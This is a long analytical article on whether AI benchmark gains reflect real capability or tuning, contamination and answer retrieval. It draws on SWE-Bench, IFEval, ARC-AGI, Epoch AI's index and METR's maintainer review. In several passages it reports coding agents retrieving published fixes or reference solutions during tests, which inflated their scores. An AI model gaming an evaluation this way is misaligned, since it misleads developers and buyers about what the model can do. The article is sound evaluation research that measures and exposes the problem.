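Newer issues may be harder, however, or involve versions of software that the model doesn't know. To estimate this effect, a tester can add a model whose training data ends before both sets of tasks. These scores are invented:

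| Model | Tasks from early 2025 | Tasks from early 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data ends in 2024 | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Training data ends in late 2025 | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

Both sets are new to the older model, so contamination can't explain its 6-point drop. The newer model drops 6 points more than that, and contamination could explain the difference. The difference may underestimate contamination, because the older model knows less about the software of 2026 and might have dropped by less than 6 points if the newer set were only harder. Drawing both sets from the same projects helps, because otherwise the comparison also measures how well each model knows the projects.

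Like GSM1k, a time split doesn't detect tuning to a benchmark's format. New GitHub issues with hidden tests have the same format as old ones, so an agent tuned to that format keeps its advantage. Fixes also become public soon after programmers write them, so an agent tested a few months later could look them up unless the tester prevents it.

### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) isolated tuning more directly. The researchers tested 56 base models, which predict text but have had no further training as assistants, mainly on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared models from before and after November 2023 because developers' reports began in late 2023 to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining.

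Newer models might simply have had more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the compute used in pretraining, and r is the score from random guessing. Models score r until log C reaches c, after which accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

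The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. The newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

That could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tried to create a lead themselves. Using only older models, they trained one group on the practice material and not the other. The trained group gained a lead similar to the one newer models had. When the researchers gave both groups further practice, the lead disappeared.

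The researchers also changed the format of the questions, which helps to separate tuning from leaked answers. In the usual versions of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the model isn't shown a list of options. The tester checks which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, that lead disappeared.

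If newer models had mainly memorised the answers, they should have had some advantage in both formats. The results suggest that they had got better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more. For MMLU, this is strong evidence of benchmark-specific tuning.

The evidence for GSM8K is less clear. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model to reason better about arithmetic in general, which would also help its users. The researchers didn't test GSM8K in another format, so nobody can tell from this study how much of the 19-point lead was specific to the benchmark.

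Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this kind of training as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. But they argue that comparing models is misleading when only some have been trained this way. After equal training, a model's rank on GSM8K moved by 7.7 places on average, and by as many as 21. The accuracy advantage they measured for newer models over older ones, given the same amount of computing, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

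Equal practice is hard to apply to today's agents because the tester must train every model, and outsiders usually can't train the leading commercial ones. Practice tasks for agents are also expensive. Developers reportedly pay $200 to $2,000 per task, so 100,000 tasks would cost between $20 million and $200 million. A developer could still apply equal practice to its own models on a smaller scale.

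### New constraints on old skills

IFEval is a popular test of how well language models follow exact instructions about the form of an answer, such as using at most ten sentences or including certain words. It has 25 types of constraint, and a short program can check each one. By 2025, many models scored over 80%, including some very small ones.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained models on these 25 types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), they introduced IFBench, which applies 58 new types to 300 requests taken from unpublished chatbot conversations. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers concluded that most models overfit to IFEval.

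The difference in scores alone doesn't show this, because the researchers also chose challenging constraints. One requires two statements for every question, which would be difficult even for a model that had never practised for IFEval. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) also warns against treating IFBench as another sample from IFEval, because the two tests use separate sets of constraints.

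Pyatkin and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a model on 29 constraint types that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, then repeated the training with between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types added. The model scored highest on IFEval when its training included all 25, while its IFBench score depended much less on how many were added. Since only the training material changed, the extra gain on IFEval came from practising that test's constraint types.

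A model could even become tuned to the numbers in a constraint. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, or better.

Broad training did carry over to new constraints, but it had a drawback. The table shows one 8-billion-parameter model before training and after each of two versions of that training. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the overall quality of answers.

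| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Rewarding the model only for following constraints raised its score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, by 19.1 points. The model had therefore learned more than how to follow IFEval's 25 types of constraint. But its answers got worse. In one example, a model asked to work out the most profitable price for flowers and include certain words repeated those words over and over. Adding a reward for answer quality prevented most of the damage but also removed most of the gain.

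Damage like this to an untested skill can make an agent less useful as its score rises. But the experiment used small chatbots, so it doesn't show how often this happens to commercial agents.

Some of an agent's tuning may be in its scaffold, where a tester can read it. The tester doesn't have to infer tuning from scores alone if the scaffold contains instructions written for individual benchmark tasks, like those GEPA added in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

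### Putting published solutions out of reach

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and its own coding model, investigated answer retrieval in 2026. Jain describes how a language model read the records of all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, in its strongest setting, on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The model had no information about which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out.

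Cursor then repeated the tests without access to past fixes or the open web. It also tested SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, usual setup | SWE-Bench Pro, restricted | Drop on Pro | Drop on Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
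| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 point | under 1 point |

An agent that retrieves a fix may be able to solve the task anyway. If the 63% figure applies to the run that scored 87.1%, Opus 4.8 earned about 55 of those points in attempts where it retrieved the fix. Its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve fixes, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself.

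Retrieval also exaggerated progress from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models in their strongest settings, Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in the usual setup, a gain of 14.8 points. In the restricted setup, they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, a gain of 6.0 points, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. This evidence covers only two models on one benchmark.

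Some of the drop may have occurred because the agent could no longer read documentation on the web, as programmers often do. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that the restrictions alone did little harm, but Opus 4.8 may also use the web more often for legitimate purposes. Jain therefore treats the drop as an approximate measure of retrieval.

The size of the drop also depends on the instructions and the reasoning-effort setting. Agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at its strongest setting but between 3.8 and 5.2 at low, medium and high. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points. Cursor used copies of the tasks made before SWE-bench's maintainers closed one of the routes to published fixes.

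Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with Anthropic in coding models and promotes its own private benchmark as less vulnerable to retrieval. However, it reported a larger drop on SWE-Bench Pro for its own model than for Anthropic's. The result for Opus 4.6 also fits the Center for AI Safety's independent test, where blocking published fixes didn't lower that model's score below the one Anthropic had announced.

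Anthropic did not advertise the inflated score. Its own SWE-Bench Pro score for Opus 4.8 was 69.2%, below even Cursor's restricted result, according to a table of developers' self-reported scores kept by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. The same table lists the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, but readers would need to know whether the agent could reach published fixes during the test to interpret that score.

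### Public and private code

SWE-Bench Pro's designers tried to make contamination less likely from the start. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

- The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with strict copyleft licences, which can require anyone who builds on the code to publish their own under the same terms. Scale Labs expects this to discourage developers from using the projects as training data.
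- The 276 private tasks come from the unpublished code of 18 start-ups.
- The 858 held-out tasks come from a separate group of open-source projects with similar licences. Scale keeps the tasks private.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on public tasks and 17.8% on private ones, a drop of 4.9 points compared with 8.2 for GPT-5. Morph copied Scale's newer private scores on 14 September 2026. Only four models clearly used the same scaffold for both sets. The margins in the table combine the 95% margins Scale gives for each score.

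| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 points |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drops for GPT-5.4 and Meta's two models, but it could explain the drop for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores don't isolate a cause. An agent can't have memorised the private code or look up its fixes, but the code also comes from different companies and may be harder to work on. Whatever the cause, the results are useful to a buyer with private code, because an agent that does worse on unfamiliar company code may also do worse on the buyer's.

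Every model had the same tasks, so comparing their drops in score removes some of the effect of difficulty. GPT-5.4 dropped 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, going from 7.2 points ahead to 3.7 behind. GPT-5.4 may have gained more from contamination, retrieval or tuning on public code, or Claude Opus 4.6 may be better suited to the start-ups' projects. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the 95% margin on the 10.9-point difference is about 9.9 points, so the evidence that the two models' drops differ at all is weak.

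Retrieval may have affected some public scores. According to Morph, a user of the scaffold behind these results reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited access to reference solutions on 21 of 100 tasks. The scaffold's maintainers fixed the problem that month, but Scale hasn't stated which version it used. In September, someone who had submitted a score of 570 out of 731 asked Scale not to publish it. They explained that they had written seven of the solutions after seeing earlier attempts fail, and that 371 results contained traces of later public code or tests.

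The held-out tasks would allow a better comparison. They come from public projects with similar licences, so they should resemble the public tasks more closely than the start-ups' code does. With 731 public tasks and 858 held-out ones, the 95% margin of error on the difference in scores would be roughly 5 points for an agent that solves about half the tasks. If the agent had no access to published fixes and the two groups of projects were equally difficult, a larger drop on the held-out tasks would suggest contamination or adaptive overfitting. Scale uses the held-out set for its own analysis and doesn't plan to publish the results on its public leaderboards.

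## Whether gains carry over to unfamiliar tests

Tests that the developer did not aim at can reveal tuning to a benchmark's format, which new tasks in the same format can't. If agents had become more capable in general, their scores on popular benchmarks and unfamiliar tests should rise together, whereas gains from tuning to a few popular benchmarks alone would not predict gains on unfamiliar tests. It is hard to find unfamiliar tests because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on.

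### Many benchmarks on one scale

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories.

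The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this agreement to place models on a single scale, even if they never took the same tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from education, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

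expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the available results. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

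A benchmark's slope matters when judging sudden jumps in its scores. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement produces more than twice the gain on the steeper benchmark, even without any tuning.

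Some of the scores come from developers' own reports, which may leave out unflattering results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, but neither step protects the index when developers optimise models for its benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index will overestimate some models if developers have done this.

### One large factor and some "Claudiness"

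Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much a single number leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

The largest component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest were fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30. The benchmarks with those 12 weights covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, coding and games. A model that did well on one of these benchmarks tended to do well on the others.

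The next component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so the analyst named it "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's public emphasis on agents that write code and use computers. The analysis doesn't show whether the component reflects a real speciality or tuning to tests of that speciality.

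The large common factor is evidence against narrow overfitting. If each developer had tuned its models to a few favourite benchmarks, those models would have high scores on those benchmarks and ordinary scores on others. The analysis would then have found several moderate-sized factors, each linked to a developer. If all developers had tuned to the same few benchmarks, those benchmarks would have had most of the heavy weights.

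But a common factor can also arise because newer models are better at many things. Suppose two unrelated skills each add 10 points a year to their own benchmark, and each score also varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two scores would have a correlation of 0.84 among models released evenly over four years, but only 0.08 among models released evenly over six months. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises its own correlations. Its component analysis also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the data look more uniform than they are.

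Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it raises results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The analyst took Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments as stronger evidence.

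A contingent world doesn't have to involve overfitting, since a model trained separately for law and programming may be useful for both. The common factor also doesn't rule out tuning to features that most benchmarks share, such as a complete task description and an answer that a program can check. Training on such tasks could raise scores on all 41 benchmarks without making an agent any better at vague requests. In the earlier two-skill example, the common factor could measure only *a*, the ability to solve fully specified tasks, and not *b*.

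### ARC-AGI and its changes of format

The ARC-AGI benchmarks provide something like a natural experiment, because their designers changed the test after AI systems began to do well on it. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the original in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. They rose sharply once developers built models that reason at length before they answer.

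ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but tasks that require longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original. By December 2025, the highest score that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmarks, had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5 on tasks that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

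In March 2026 ARC Prize changed the format completely. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions, so the player has to explore, discover the goal and reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives 0.50% as the highest score among leading models at launch, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model reached 63% on ARC-AGI-2. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3.

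Part of this steep drop comes from the scoring. ARC-AGI-2 scores count solved tasks, while ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions the agent needs. On each level, the scorer divides the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needed by the agent's number, then squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score. An agent that finished only the first level of every such game, with four times as many actions as the human, would score about 0.4%.

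The average person doesn't score 100% either. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that an average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard scaffold and 99.9% in another.

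### What the other scaffold changes

In the Standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at every reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
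| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning when its memory was intact. Much of the difficulty in the Standard scaffold therefore seems to come from having to reconstruct what the model had already worked out. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

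OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves from long games. When OpenAI turned on settings that retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so they should help its customers as well.

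Whether a scaffold inflates a score depends on which decisions it takes over. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure. In the paper's own data-collection benchmark, the scaffold did so much of the work that a simple script scored 96.8 and two leading models scored 97.5. By this standard, the Provider Adapter is fairly harmless, because it manages memory but leaves exploration, goal-finding and planning to the model.

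Comparing models over time still requires testing them in the same scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol. Better memory management can't explain that gain, because both models faced the same restriction.

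### General progress or a new target

ARC Prize itself believes that developers overfitted to the earlier versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's competition, says the foundation can't determine whether this happened "accidentally or intentionally". Keeping the test tasks private didn't prevent it, because they resembled the public ones too closely. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model would then have practised almost every kind of rule before the real test.

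ARC-AGI represents colours as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how many points that added to its score. A model could also have learned the colour code from public discussion of the benchmark.

The original benchmark was also exposed to ordinary adaptive overfitting. Its private set had only 100 tasks, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them to contestants. For 10,000 systems fixed in advance, the earlier formula gives a possible error of 25 points on 100 tasks, although typical errors would be much smaller.

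ARC Prize designed the new version with both problems in mind. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and the private games were harder and had mostly different mechanics. In a separate experiment, researchers built general-purpose scaffolds while looking at three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the scaffolds on games the researchers had not seen. One scaffold reflected human ingenuity but helped only where the new game suited it. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

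This is why a very high score from someone's own scaffold should be treated with caution. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, more than three times the model's official score. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, so the claim means little unless the tests used private games.

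Astra's result is better evidence of general progress. It earned its score on private games unlike the public ones, using a scaffold with no game-specific advice. ARC Prize's staff saw it write compact notes on each game's rules and use them to plan. In the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called this a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published at launch.

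The timing is also consistent with developers quickly targeting the benchmark. They had seen the format since a preview in July 2025, and the score went from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months of the full launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* mentions more than a million plays, so developers had plenty of material to learn from. ARC Prize warned at launch that a developer could train a model on many synthetic lookalike games. It doesn't say in its post on Astra whether OpenAI did so, and scores on the private games can't show this because those games share the public games' format.

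The rapid rise in scores is weaker evidence of targeting than it seems. ARC Prize observes that leading models tend either to miss a game's mechanics or to understand them and play about as efficiently as people. A modest improvement in understanding could therefore turn many near-zero scores into high ones, as on any benchmark where scores rise steeply with ability.

Astra is probably much better at learning unfamiliar grid games, but it is not yet clear whether it has improved as much at learning other unfamiliar things. ARC Prize says that it is not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence, and that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

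### Public tests beside unpublished ones

CAISI has compared models on both public benchmarks and ones that developers can't see. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, it compared results on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen with results on its own set, which it had fixed before it knew the results. DeepSeek's benchmarks put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI's put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

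Overfitting is only one possible reason for uneven scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of Opus 4.6 or beat it on all five of CAISI's science and mathematics tests, but trailed by 14 points in cybersecurity and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2. The cybersecurity challenges come from a public platform, so secret test questions can't fully explain the gaps. The model may just be better at science than at working as an agent.

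Software allows a closer comparison because CAISI used one public and one unpublished benchmark. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, requires an agent to rewrite a command-line program in another language. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passes. The table combines results from the DeepSeek evaluation and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
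|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The gaps are much wider on the unpublished test, PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it falls well below even Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini drops just as far, so these results do not by themselves show that the Chinese developers overfitted to public benchmarks. PortBench may be a harder test that separates strong models from weak ones more sharply.

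A steep slope can't explain a change in ranking, because the ECI's formula always gives the more capable model the higher expected score, whatever the benchmark's slope or difficulty. But Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and trails it by 17.3 on PortBench. If the errors are independent, these differences are about 2.6 and 3.6 times their standard errors, based on CAISI's figures, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

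Something other than general capability must therefore affect at least one of the scores. Opus 4.8 may have benefited from contamination, answer retrieval or tuning on the public benchmark, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at translating programs. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, scores rose by about 8 points on SWE-bench Verified but by less than 1 on PortBench, which suggests that the public score is the one affected. In Cursor's experiment on a related benchmark, much of the gain between these two models also disappeared when they had no access to published fixes. But the standard error of Opus 4.8's PortBench score alone is 4 points, so a real gain of 8 points on PortBench is still possible.

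CAISI ran these agents in a common scaffold, which may suit some models better than others. It is also a US agency comparing American products with Chinese ones, but that possible conflict of interest doesn't apply to its ranking of Opus 4.8 below GPT-5.5, since both are American. CAISI has also evaluated models from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. It describes its results for the later Kimi K3, which come from a small set of public and private tests, as preliminary.

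### Results that would separate the two readings

Tests that developers could not have prepared for can help distinguish general progress from targeting. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. It says this is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model, and because benchmarks that top models do badly on tend to attract the most attention.

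That selection also affects ARC-AGI-3. Its designers wanted to measure what people could do and AI could not, so a low score at launch was likely whether or not developers had overfitted to ARC-AGI-2. In a fairer test, the designers would choose tasks only by how hard people find them, before any model had tried them, and keep the tasks that models solve easily.

A tester could then run several generations of models on the new test at once. Suppose that, based on scores on popular benchmarks, a new model should beat an older one by 20 points. A gain of about that size would be evidence of general progress. A gain of only 5 points, repeated across several such tests in different formats, would suggest that the popular benchmarks exaggerate the improvement. A shortfall on one test would prove little, because the new model might just be weak in that subject.

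For ARC-AGI-3, the most informative test would compare Astra and Sol, with the same memory settings, on unpublished games that look nothing like coloured grids but still require exploration without instructions. If Astra's lead were about as large there, training on lookalike grid games could not explain much of it. If the lead nearly vanished while people found both kinds of game equally hard, targeting the benchmark would be the better explanation.

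## Whether work that passes the tests would be accepted

An agent can do well on a test it has never seen and still produce work that nobody would use, because a program usually grades the new test too. To check for this, researchers can keep the same tasks but give the work that passed the tests to the people who would have to accept it. For SWE-bench, these are the projects' maintainers.

The reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of work, because some of them treat the two differently. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who refuse AI-generated code on principle, and others whose only stated reason for marking a pull request as slop was that it looked AI-generated. The researchers should also include human work, preferably work that maintainers previously accepted, because reviewers disagree with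 one another and will reject some good human work too.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR ran this check in its March 2026 study, recruiting four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and pass rates on these tasks were close to the rates on the full set.

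The patches, or proposed code changes, came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, and about 265 of those had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check that assumption, they had maintainers look at 31 failing patches on 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid fix had failed the tests. However, the researchers hadn't chosen those patches at random, and OpenAI has found unfair tests elsewhere in the benchmark.

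The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood when the issue was new. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason and estimated how close it was to being acceptable. The researchers didn't tell them who had written each patch. They also removed stray debugging files and told the maintainers not to expect new tests, both of which helped the agents. Maintainers saw the same task several times with different patches, but they didn't become noticeably stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

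### Dividing by 68%

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the human patches. Most of the rest needed little work, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

METR treats 68% as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its patches on 34%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%, so the gap is 10 points instead of 26. The automatic score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

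Dividing in this way assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by mistake. The baseline may also be too high, because maintainers could have recognised some human patches already in their projects. That would make the adjusted scores too low.

The average gap of 24.2 points includes this adjustment. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply an average automatic score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23% before adjustment, or 33% after.

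The gap's standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, the 68% of human patches that maintainers accepted. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% margin is about 13 points. If the true baseline were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The gap would disappear only if the baseline were about 39%, far below the observed 68%, so the gap in level is well established for these projects and models.

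### Whether the gap is growing

The evidence that the gap grew by 9.6 points a year is much weaker. The table gives METR's results by project, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number in the last column means acceptance rose faster than the automatic score.

| Project | Reviewers | Gap in level | Yearly growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points (10.0) |
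| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points (4.1) | 21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points (5.2) | 23.7 points (10.5) |
| All three | 4 | 24.2 points (2.7) | 9.6 points (5.5) |

All three projects have a gap in level, although one strict reviewer could explain the size of the gap in pytest. The trend is in the opposite direction in scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers.

For all three projects together, the 95% interval for the trend runs from about −1 to 20 points a year. If the researchers leave out GPT-5, which wasn't the top model on the benchmark at its release, the estimate falls to 4.1 points a year, with an interval from about −20 to 28. Without the adjustment for human patches, the estimate is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

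Even if the gap really is growing by 9.6 points a year, this would not show that developers are optimising more narrowly for the tests. The adjusted and unadjusted figures imply that the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Adjusted acceptance averaged 58% of the automatic score. If that share had stayed constant, the gap would have grown by nearly 12 points a year, slightly more than it did, because agents were passing more tests. Overfitting to the tests should make the share fall. These figures show no such fall, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

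METR also expressed the gap as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions, which METR describes as a roughly sevenfold overstatement. Most tasks in the benchmark are short, so the estimates are unstable. They don't establish whether the two horizons are growing at different rates, since the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

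### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In others, the patch broke different code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed every test. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the researchers attributed "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to such basic errors.

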